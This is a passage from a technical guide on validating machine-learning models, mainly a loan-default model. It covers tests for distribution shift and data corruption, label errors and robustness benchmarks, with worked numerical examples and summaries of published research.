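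Those results reflect repairs made after Yin and colleagues found seven undocumented defects in three programs while preparing the comparison. One of the programs, Backtrader, by default divided the user's commission rate by 100, so a cost of 0.18% became 0.0018%, and the results still looked plausible. Another, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message. The researchers noticed because the results differed from those of the other programs.

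A credit test can also go wrong without anyone noticing. The validator's program has to match each prediction with an outcome, usually by loan number. Suppose the collections department gives 60 of the 460 defaulted loans new numbers, and the program drops loans it cannot match. The report will show 400 defaults, and the model that failed when defaults were assumed to be independent will look almost perfectly calibrated. Counting the loans before and after matching would quickly reveal the error.

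Banks may overlook back-testing programs because their policies focus on models. Yin and colleagues point out that the 2011 guidance did not mention back-testing software. In SR 26-2, the agencies' definition of a model excludes deterministic software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and a program that only matches and counts loans seems to fit that description.

Yin and colleagues recommend checking results with at least two independent programs of different design, because a single alternative reveals only some of the faults. This assumes that the programs don't share an error, which they will if both read the same faulty file. A validator can also run the program on artificial loans for which the right answer is known. The researchers did something similar with commission-free trading, where every program had to agree. But that test misses a program that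 misreads commissions, because the program still gives the right answer when the commission is zero. The artificial loans should therefore include difficult cases, such as renumbered loans, early repayments and borrowers with two accounts.

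## Testing how a model performs when the data shift

The loan model's 10% error rate applies to the kinds of borrowers in the test sample. If the lender expects different customers next year, a validator can use the same past loans to estimate how the model would perform on those customers. The table lists the main tests, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
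| Splitting by time, place or group | Old loans with outcomes, marked by year, region or group | The coming change resembles one already in the records |
| Reweighting to a future mix | Old loans with outcomes, plus new applications or an assumed mix | Borrowers with the same inputs default as often as before |
| Searching for the worst-off subgroup | Old loans with outcomes, a list of characteristics and a minimum subgroup size | As for reweighting, and no type of borrower grows beyond a set limit |
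| Separating changed inputs from changed relations | Loans with outcomes from both the old and the new population | Enough similar borrowers exist in both |

### Splitting by time, place or group

The validator holds back a whole year, region or group of borrowers rather than a random sample of loans, retrains the model on the rest and tests it on the part held back. A lender with branches in ten regions could train on nine and test on the tenth. This tests a retrained copy, so the result is evidence about the developers' method more than about the model in use.

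In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks this way from public data on finance, health, education and politics. They compared 19 methods, tuning each one without using the held-out group. The table shows how much accuracy well-tuned boosted trees lost on four of the tasks.

| Prediction | Data split by | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
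|---|---|---|
| A student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| A borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| A diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| An employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

These figures show how large a drop can be. They don't measure how often drops occur, because Gardner and colleagues kept only datasets on which good models lost accuracy. The credit result also comes from an unusually harsh split, since few lenders would train a model on borrowers at one level of risk and then use it on borrowers at another.

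WILDS, a benchmark that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, applies the same idea to ten datasets of images, text and other data. In one of them, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of land use. Li, Namkoong and Xia tested four neural networks on this dataset in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024). The networks classified 59% to 61% of images from up to 2013 correctly, but only 51% to 56% of images from 2016 to 2018. For the later images from Africa, they classified only 31% to 38% correctly. Splitting the results by year alone would have hidden most of the problem, so a validator should also look at combinations such as year and region.

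### Reweighting to a future mix

A split can test only changes that are already in the records. With reweighting, the validator can estimate performance on a mix of borrowers that the lender has never had. Each old loan counts more if its type is about to become more common:

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

estimated error rate = Σ *w* · error / Σ *w*

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of borrowers with inputs *x* in the old data, *q*(*x*) is their share in the future mix, and "error" is 1 for a misclassified loan and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender expects salaried and self-employed borrowers to become equally common.

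| Borrowers | Old share | Future share | Weight | Error rate | Contribution to future error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 8% | 4 points |
| Self-employed | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 18% | 9 points |

The forecast is an error rate of 13% instead of 10%. It is less precise than the original figure because it depends heavily on only 2,000 loans. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

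*n*(eff) = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*² = 10,000² / (8,000 × 0.625² + 2,000 × 2.5²) = 6,400

The forecast is therefore roughly as precise as one from 6,400 equally weighted loans. If the self-employed share rose to 90%, the effective sample size would fall to about 2,500.

The validator can now test the lender's robustness claim that the error rate will not exceed 12% at a self-employed share of 30%. Reweighting the old data gives an error rate of 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10.3% to 11.7%, which supports the claim. The data would not support the same limit at a share above 40%, because the forecast error rate there exceeds 12%.

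With dozens of inputs, nobody can list the share of every type of borrower. The validator can instead train a classifier to tell new applications from old ones. If the classifier gives an old application a probability *π* of being new, that application's weight is proportional to *π* / (1 − *π*). This method requires recent applications but not their outcomes. It fails for new applicants unlike anyone in the old data, because there is no similar old loan to give more weight to.

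#### When the forecast fails

Reweighting by employment alone is accurate only if the new self-employed customers resemble the old ones. Suppose the 2,000 self-employed borrowers in the sample include 1,500 with established businesses, whose error rate is 14%, and 500 with businesses less than two years old, whose error rate is 30%. If future self-employed borrowers are evenly divided between these groups, their error rate will be 22% and the overall rate 15%. The validator can account for this difference by including the age of the business in the weights.

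Reweighting the old sample cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and default. Suppose self-employed borrowers also start to default for a new reason, such as a change in tax rules, and the model's error rate for them rises from 18% to 26%. The overall error rate is then 17%, but the forecast is still 13%, because the tax change affected nobody in the old sample. The confidence interval, about 12.1% to 13.9%, does not reflect this risk either, because it accounts only for sampling error, on the assumption that the relation stays the same.

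For label shift, the validator weights the loans by outcome instead of by inputs. Suppose the model wrongly approved 200 of the 400 defaulters in the test sample and wrongly refused 800 of the 9,600 others. If the default rate doubles to 8% and defaulters look the same as before, the predicted error rate is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 8.3%, or about 11.7%.

Such a change can also alter which system is best. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, compared three ways to check X-ray images of welds: a neural network, a human inspector assumed to be perfect at £350 an image, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the welds that the network flags for the costlier defects. The hybrid would be cheapest when more than 82.4% of welds were sound if every defect were porosity (gas pockets), or more than 87.2% if every defect were a crack. Only 77 of the 246 images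 in the network's test set showed sound welds, so its raw accuracy there was a poor guide to either case.

#### Population change or faulty data

Before reweighting, the validator has to know why the inputs changed. Suppose the share of applicants with no recorded debt rises from 10% to 25%. More debt-free people may be applying, or the lender's software may be treating blanks in the credit bureau's feed as zeros. Reweighting is appropriate in the first case but not in the second, because the additional applicants who appear debt-free may owe a great deal.

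*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes. For the loan model, the validator could give debt-free borrowers more weight to imitate a new population, and set the debt of randomly chosen past borrowers to zero to imitate the fault. Running the model on each version shows how much accuracy it loses and how much a repair would recover. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The validator still has to establish how much of the change comes from each cause, for instance by asking the bureau.

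### Searching for the worst-off subgroup

Reweighting requires somebody to name the future mix. When nobody can, the validator can search for the worst one within limits. Li and colleagues choose a minimum size *α* and look for the subgroup of at least that size on which the model does worst:

*W*(*α*) = max E[ *μ*(*Z*) ] over all subgroups with a share of at least *α*

*Z* is the set of characteristics that may define a subgroup, and *μ*(*z*) is the model's average error for people with characteristics *z*. The answer is the average of *μ* over the share *α* of people for whom *μ* is highest. Banks use the same calculation, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure their worst losses.

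For the loan model, *Z* could be employment and time in the current job or business.

| Borrowers | Loans | Misclassified loans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, under two years | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Salaried, under two years | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
| Self-employed, two years or more | 1,500 | 210 | 14% |
| Salaried, two years or more | 7,000 | 420 | 6% |

To find the worst 20%, the validator takes 2,000 loans from the top of the table. These are all the loans from the two groups with under two years in their job or business, plus 500 from the established self-employed. Their error rate is (150 + 220 + 70) / 2,000, or 22%. The self-employed as a whole are also 20% of borrowers, but their error rate is only 18%. A validator who compared only employment groups would miss that the model does badly on people who recently started a job or business.

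*W*(*α*) is also an upper limit on the overall error rate after future changes in the mix of borrowers, provided that no type becomes more than 1/*α* times as common and the relation between inputs and default stays the same. Li and colleagues suggest setting a maximum acceptable error rate and finding the smallest *α* that meets it. For a maximum of 12%, this *α* is two-thirds, so the error rate stays within 12% as long as no type grows by more than half. A rise in the self-employed share from 20% to 30% is growth by half, so the lender's claim just holds even if the newcomers are the least favourable mix allowed. This calculation does not include a margin for sampling error.

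This calculation is harder with many characteristics, because almost every borrower is then unique and the validator knows only whether the model was right or wrong about each one. Picking the 2,000 loans with the worst results would select all 1,000 errors and give a meaningless error rate of 50%. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the data to predict where the first one will err. They use the rest of the data to select the borrowers with the highest predicted error and correct the estimate with the errors that actually occurred. They then swap the parts and average the results. If the second model cannot identify the borrowers the first one gets wrong, the estimate will be too low, so a low estimate may only reflect a poor search.

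#### How the search performed

On the satellite images, choosing a model by the search worked better than choosing by the average. A network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the old images, but one based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, did best in the worst subgroups. The CLIP network was also the most accurate on the later images, both overall (56%) and in Africa (38%). Li and colleagues included CLIP because other researchers had already found it robust, so this is modest evidence.

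They also tested models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. A linear model did about as well as random forests and boosted trees, even in the 5% of patients where the models did worst. But in that subgroup, every model's prediction loss was up to six times its average. A hospital could reasonably choose the linear model for its simplicity, but should still worry about using it for every patient.

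Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a more targeted search, in which some characteristics keep their present distribution while others may change. If *V* stands for the fixed characteristics and *h* is the chance of including a person in the subgroup, they add the condition

E[ *h* | *V* ] = *α* for every value of *V*

Suppose the lender expects the self-employed share to stay at 20% but fears more applicants who have just started work. The validator takes the worst fifth of each employment group separately, which gives 256 errors among 1,600 salaried borrowers and 120 among 400 self-employed borrowers. The combined error rate is 18.8%, lower than the 22% from the unrestricted search, because holding the self-employed share at 20% rules out some of the worse mixes of borrowers.

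Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model for diagnosing sepsis, using 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. They kept demographics and disease rates fixed and let doctors' use of a laboratory test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The search closely predicted the model's lower accuracy at the second hospital, within its 95% confidence interval. The result is encouraging but covers only one pair of hospitals in the same network. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a disease that only 2.1% of patients have.

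Li and colleagues argue that this method's correction for errors in the second model does not work as claimed, because it treats the cut-off for the worst group as a separate estimate. They also argue that the proof contains mistakes. A validator can use either program without settling this dispute. Running the chosen program on artificial loans with a known worst-off group will show whether it finds the right answer.

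### Separating changed inputs from changed relations

When outcomes from the new population are available, the validator can ask why performance fell. This is often possible before a bank adopts a vendor's model, since the bank can run it on its own past loans and compare the results with the vendor's. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in error into three parts:

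change in error = ( E_S[*R*_old] − E_old[*R*_old] ) + E_S[ *R*_new − *R*_old ] + ( E_new[*R*_new] − E_S[*R*_new] )

*R*_old and *R*_new are the model's error rates for a given type of person in the old and new populations. *S* is an artificial population, made up mostly of types that are common in both:

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *q*(*x*) / ( *p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*) )

The middle part compares people of the same type, so it measures the effect of the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The outer parts measure the effect of the changed inputs. To estimate these parts, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the old population from the new one, then use its probabilities to reweight both samples towards *S*.

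In the loan example with the new tax rules, the error rate rises by 7 points, from 10% to 17%. With a shared population *S* that is 68% salaried and 32% self-employed, the changed inputs account for 1.2 + 3.3 = 4.5 points and the changed relation for 2.5. A validator could instead change the mix first, which raises the error rate from 10% to 13%, and then the relation, which raises it to 17%. By this method, the relation accounts for 4 points. So for the same borrowers, the changed relation accounts for 36% of the increase by the first method and 57% by the second. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of *S*, but a validator should not rely on an exact percentage.

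Even a rough split of the accuracy drop between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcome can help in choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, without education among its inputs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed the drop mainly to a changed relation, which suggested a missing input, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a different model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, the method attributed the drop to changed inputs. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people to give more weight, so they had to add some, which raised accuracy from 66% to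 73%.

The researchers had created these shifts themselves, so they knew which diagnosis was right. A validator usually doesn't.

### Which shifts occur in tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used the same decomposition to find which kind of shift is more common in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five datasets on incomes, house moves, public health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from others, using 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

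The paper reports on 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changed relations accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, although its introduction gives the figure as 80%. They accounted for more than 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the pairs, which matters because the choice of shared population can move a pair across the 50% line.

The likely explanation is missing inputs. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, but a row of census data leaves out much of what determines somebody's income. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained in California lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency to the inputs cut the loss to about 2 points. The same input made no real difference in South Dakota, so adding it did not make the model robust to shifts in general.

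Gardner and colleagues had tentatively suggested the opposite for the drops in TableShift that neither ordinary accuracy nor a change in the frequency of outcomes could explain. They thought changed inputs might be the main cause, because changes in a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in the inputs. But this correlation is little evidence of what caused the errors, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs and would follow them whether or not the relation between inputs and outcomes had also changed.

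They found that accuracy fell more where the frequency of outcomes changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but this doesn't settle the question either. Defaults can become more common because riskier people apply or because the same people have become riskier. WhyShift provides better evidence, but it mostly compares places and includes no medical or credit data. A lender in a stable economy with stable rules may well face changes mainly in the inputs.

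### Whether special training helps

Many researchers have tried to train models that still perform well when the data shift. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, considers a set of possible populations and minimises the error on the worst one instead of the average error. These methods have had disappointing results on tabular data.

- An early test on patient records, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), found no method that consistently improved on ordinary training, whether for the average patient or for the worst-off group.
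- In TableShift, no method consistently beat boosted trees. Special training often narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar groups, but mostly by making models worse on the familiar ones.
- In WhyShift, tree ensembles did well on new populations in six of seven settings. They lost about as much accuracy as other models, so their advantage probably came from being better to begin with.

The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended WhyShift to eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods. Robust training still did no better than ordinary training, and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes were still the most common problem. Details such as the type of model and how the researchers tuned it mattered more than the set of populations the training was meant to protect against.

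Cai and colleagues show how such training can fail. The method DANN trains a network to represent images in a way that hides whether they come from the old or the new population. On the WILDS satellite images, it reduced the performance loss from changed inputs. But the relation between these representations and the correct labels became less stable, and the network did no better on new images than one trained the ordinary way.

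Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. Developers pre-train a neural network on many tables, often artificial ones, and it can then make predictions for a new table after reading the labelled rows, without the usual training. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, these models are competitive with tree ensembles, but most developers train and test them on data that do not shift, and there is limited research on how they perform when data do shift. One exception is *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), whose developers pre-trained it on artificial tables in which the relations change over time. It outperformed boosted trees in their tests on drifting data. The approach is promising for gradual change, but there is no obvious way for it to account in advance for a sudden change such as a new tax rule. A lender that switches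 to a foundation model should repeat the tests it ran on its previous model.

Data from the new population helped more reliably than special training. In the Puerto Rico case, Liu and colleagues found that adding 250 people from there helped more when they came from the groups in which the relation had changed most than when they were chosen at random. A small sample from the new population also helped in choosing between models. For a lender entering a new region, a few hundred pilot loans may therefore be a better investment than a new algorithm, even though the lender has to wait a year for the outcomes.

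### Accuracy on the line and underspecification

Choosing a model would be simpler if the best one on old data were also the best on new data. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported a pattern close to this for images, which they called "accuracy on the line". When they plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points lay near a straight line. All the models might lose accuracy on new data, but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

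Gardner and colleagues found a similar trend across TableShift, with a correlation of 0.81. But that figure combines 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in any population. A validator choosing between two credit models needs to know whether the pattern holds within one task. Liu and colleagues checked this by plotting 22 methods, each with 200 settings, for individual shifts. In the table, R² is the share of variation in new accuracy that a straight line predicts from old accuracy.

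| Shift and prediction | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger to older people, income (artificial shift) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| New York in 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| New York City to Bogotá, taxi journey time | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
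| California to Oregon, accident severity | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

A straight line relates models' accuracy on the original data to their accuracy on the new data well when mainly the inputs change, but mostly poorly when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. This pattern is loose, since the line fit the taxi data better than it fit three other shifts in which changes in that relation played a smaller part. Accuracy on the Californian data was almost useless for choosing a model for Oregon.

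Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied the related problem of underspecification, which occurs when the training data and the ordinary test do not determine which of many equally good models the software will produce. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed and found that the networks performed almost identically on ordinary test data but varied much more on stress tests, such as tests on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. They found similar problems in models for language and health records.

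The validator can check the loan model for this by retraining it 20 times with different random seeds. Suppose every version misclassifies about 10% of the ordinary test loans, but the error rate ranges from 12% to 17% across versions in a region held back from training. The model's performance in such a region then depends partly on luck. The lender can choose the version that did best there, but it needs another held-back region to estimate how well that version will do, because the best of 20 results is also partly luck.

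### What past data cannot guarantee

Every forecast above depends on an assumption about the future, because very different outcomes could follow the same past loans. If borrowers behave as before, the loan model's error rate stays at 10%. If every borrower who would have repaid defaults instead, and vice versa, the error rate rises to 90%. No calculation on the past loans can show which will happen, so none can guarantee an error rate below 90%.

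The second future is absurd, but ruling it out requires knowledge about lending that is not in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a more realistic example of the same limit. Emergency department data alone are not enough to reliably estimate how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

An assumption about the size of the shift does give a bound:

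future error rate ≤ past error rate + *TV*

*TV* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the old population and in the new one, including events that involve outcomes. If the only change is that the self-employed share rises from 20% to 50%, the distance is 0.3 and the bound is 10% + 30% = 40%. The bound is correct but far above the actual 13%, because it allows for the model being wrong about every additional self-employed borrower. The distance is also very hard to estimate with many inputs, and impossible to estimate without outcomes from the new population if the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed.

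#### Replacing an assumption with a check

Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan (2023) proposed testable learning with distribution shift, which does not assume that the new inputs resemble the old ones. An algorithm receives old cases with outcomes and new cases without them, then either produces a model with a guaranteed error rate on the new cases or produces none. To rule out algorithms that never produce a model, the definition requires the algorithm to produce one, with high probability, whenever the old and new inputs have the same distribution.

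A linear rule, for example, denies loans to applicants whose weighted sum of inputs exceeds a threshold. Many slightly different linear rules may fit the old loans almost perfectly and disagree about only a few applicants near the threshold. If only 1% of new applicants fall where any of these rules disagree, and one of the rules is right about everybody, then each rule is wrong about at most 1%. If many new applicants fall there, the old loans don't settle how to treat them, and the algorithm can refuse.

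This check replaces the assumption about inputs but not the one about relations. Without new outcomes, the algorithm cannot detect that self-employed people with the same applications have begun to default more often. The guarantee therefore requires some rule of the chosen kind to work well on both populations. If the best such rule still makes errors, the guaranteed error rate is higher.

Computation is the other obstacle. Checking every pair of rules is impossible, so the published algorithms use shortcuts that require the old inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For one linear boundary through the centre of the data, the time needed then grows only polynomially with the number of inputs *d*. For rules that combine *k* linear boundaries, the running time of the 2023 algorithm to reach error *ε* was about

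*d* raised to the power (*k* / *ε*)^O(1)

Here O(1) stands for a constant. With 100 inputs, raising the power from 3 to 10 increases the number of steps from a million to 10²⁰. In 2024 the same researchers found an algorithm for boundaries through the centre. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs but still exponential in a power of *k* / *ε*. They also proved that a broad class of algorithms cannot handle combinations of even two general boundaries in polynomial time.

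The lender cannot obtain such a guarantee for its model, because real loan applications do not follow a bell curve and several hundred decision trees are far more complicated than a few linear boundaries. The validator can still use the idea by running the 20 retrained versions on new applications and counting how often they disagree. Frequent disagreement is a good reason to send those applications to a loan officer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are reliable, because 20 versions are a small sample of the models that fit the old loans, and all were trained on data from borrowers who had never faced the new tax rules.

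## Testing how a model handles corrupted data

In a corruption test, the validator keeps the same borrowers but deliberately damages their records. This differs from a shift test, in which the validator changes the mix of borrowers and assumes their records are accurate. If the model classifies a borrower correctly before the damage and wrongly afterwards, the damage caused the error, because nothing else has changed.

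### Kinds of fault

| Fault | Example at the lender | How the validator imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Applicants guess their monthly spending | Add random errors to the field, small at first and then larger |
| Missing values | A scanner loses the second page of some forms | Blank the field in a share of records |
| Wrong units | A clerk enters monthly income in the field for annual income | Divide income by 12 in a share of records |
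| Stale feed | The credit bureau's file stops updating | Replace each debt figure with the one from three months earlier |
| Wrong labels | Late bookings make repaid loans look like defaults | Change "repaid" to "default" in a share of records |

Wrong labels distort the test results of a model already in use and the training of the next model. They cannot change the current model's decisions, because it does not use labels as inputs.

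In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) present software for injecting faults into data and describe faults they came across in real systems. In one, a programmer replaced missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. In another, a team prepared training data and live data in separate cloud systems, and the two sets of code gradually diverged. A hold-out test would probably miss that fault if the test data came through the same code as the training data.

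The validator also has to decide which records to damage. Schelter and colleagues offer three patterns. Faults may occur completely at random, as with the faulty scanner. They may depend on other fields, for example if self-employed applicants leave income blank more often because they have no payslips. Or they may depend on the value itself, as when people with large debts prefer not to state them. Random damage is the easiest to inject but probably the least realistic. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns, they could predict very accurately from the other fields which values were missing.

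### A corruption test on the loan model

The lender's record of past incidents is the best source of realistic faults and severities. Suppose it shows that after the application form changed, clerks entered monthly income as annual income in 5% of applications. The validator copies the 10,000 test loans, divides income by 12 in 500 of them chosen at random, and runs all 10,000 through the complete system, including the code that cleans the inputs.

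| Records | Loans | Errors before the damage | Errors after the damage | Error rate after the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income correct | 9,500 | 950 | 950 | 10% |
| Income wrong | 500 | 50 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 11.5% |

The model passes because its overall misclassification rate is within the lender's 12% limit. But it makes the wrong decision for about 200 of the 500 people (40%) whose income the clerk entered wrongly. At a default rate of 4%, only about 20 of the 500 would default, so at least 180 of the 200 errors are refusals of people who would have repaid.

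A limit on the average is a weak test of a rare fault. If *f* is the share of damaged records and *e* the error rate on them, then

overall error rate = (1 − *f*) · 10% + *f* · *e*

With *f* at 5%, the overall error rate stays within 12% until *e* passes 50%, so the lender could decide the affected applications by tossing a coin and still meet its criterion. Before the test, it should set a second criterion for the damaged records alone, such as an error rate of no more than 15%.

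A test that damages records at random can also hide harm to a group. Suppose only self-employed applicants fill in the confusing form, so all 500 wrong incomes are theirs. If the model again misclassifies 40% of the damaged records, the overall error rate is 11.1%, which looks better than before because the model already made more errors on these borrowers. But the error rate for all self-employed borrowers rises from 18% to 23.5%.

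The validator can estimate *e* more precisely by damaging all 10,000 records instead of 500, which narrows the 95% confidence interval from about 36–44% to 39–41%. The formula then gives the overall error rate for any share of damaged records. This works only if damage to one record doesn't affect the others. It would fail, for instance, if the lender's software filled blanks with the average of that day's applications.

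### Testing the checks on incoming data

When the model fails such a test, the lender may do better to catch bad records than to train a model that tolerates them. Schelter and colleagues reached this view after blanking four fields in the inputs of a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. They removed between 1% and 99% of the values and repeated each test ten times. Gaps in the field for type of employer made almost no difference, while gaps in marital status did the most damage. They tried filling the gaps with a placeholder, the most common value or a value predicted by another model, and none of these methods worked best in every case.

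They then tested the checks on a model that predicts whether shoppers found a video game review helpful. They used software to derive rules from the training data, such as each field's type and permitted values. They then applied 250 randomly generated corruptions and counted one as harmful if it cut the model's AUC by more than 3% from 0.788, its value on clean data.

| | Checks raised an alarm | Checks raised no alarm |
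|---|---|---|
| Harmful corruption | 88 | 48 |
| Harmless corruption | 39 | 75 |

The checks missed about a third of the harmful corruptions. This figure doesn't predict the miss rate for other systems, because real faults don't occur with the same frequencies as randomly generated ones. One of the missed corruptions multiplied star ratings by 10, 100 or 1,000, which the checks allowed because they had no rule about the range of values. The loan model's unit error is similar, since 3,000 is as valid a number as 36,000. A rule that rejects annual incomes below 6,000 would catch that error, but would miss it for someone who earns 7,000 a month.

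Injected faults can also help the lender estimate its model's performance during the year it waits for outcomes. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020), the same three researchers used a list of typical faults and shifts to train a second model that estimates the first one's performance on new data without outcomes. Its estimates were reliable in most cases, and it beat several simpler methods even when the data contained faults that were not on the list.

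### Wrong labels in the test data

The validator counts errors by comparing decisions with recorded outcomes, but those records can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched for mistakes in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five paid workers checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels across the ten sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, were wrong. When experts also reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged, the estimate for ImageNet rose to nearly 20%.

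When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the known label errors in the ImageNet test set, the ranking of 34 models hardly changed on the full set but almost reversed on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large networks may have learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, although the researchers leave the cause open. They calculated that if the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels, so a developer who had only the original labels would choose the less accurate network.

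Wrong labels can make the loan model look either worse or better than it is. If a share *f* of labels is wrong at random and the true error rate is *e*, the test shows

measured error rate = *e* · (1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*) · *f*

If a model's true error rate is 10% and 2% of labels are wrong at random, the measured error rate is 11.6%. Suppose instead that 200 repaid loans were labelled as defaults because payments were booked late, and that the same fault in the training data taught the model to refuse 150 of these borrowers. The test counts those 150 refusals as correct and the other 50 approvals as errors, although the refusals were wrong and the approvals were right. If the test reports 1,000 errors in total, the model made 1,100 (1,000 − 50 + 150).

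A validator can find such mistakes by comparing labels with the original payment records, starting where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. In ImageNet, a flagged label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But this search would miss the 150 refusals, because the prediction matches the faulty label, so the validator should also check some randomly chosen loans.

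### Many corruptions and one score

Image researchers have the most experience with standard corruption tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The damage covers noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, so that the test measures how well a network performs on unfamiliar damage.

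For each corruption *c*, they add up the network's error rates *E* over the severities *s* and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The division adjusts for how hard each corruption is, since fog, for example, obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and a higher value is worse.

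| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Brightness | Glass blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 97 | 103 | 134 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 68 | 98 | 94 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 89 | 77 |

SqueezeNet is slightly better than AlexNet on clean images but worse on damaged ones, mainly because of its errors on JPEG-compressed images. ResNet-50 is better than both, but its score of 76.7 is an average of scores that range from 57 to 89 across types of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score by subtracting the clean error rate from each *E* before dividing. By that measure, networks had barely improved since AlexNet. They made fewer errors on damaged images mostly because they made fewer errors on all images.

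Averaging over severities also loses information. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet-C can change with the severity of the damage. A lender that expects mild noise in an input might therefore choose the wrong model if it relies on an average that includes extreme noise. The validator should report results for each fault and severity separately. The mCE also provides no pass mark, since it only compares a network with AlexNet.

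ImageNet-C is also dated. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks trained on huge collections of web images have already seen blur and compression, so they may score well because the distortions are familiar. The paper introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Results on ImageNet-C had levelled off, but the new test showed clear differences among the 58 vision models tested. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people and 11,400 trials, the best models matched or beat the best people.

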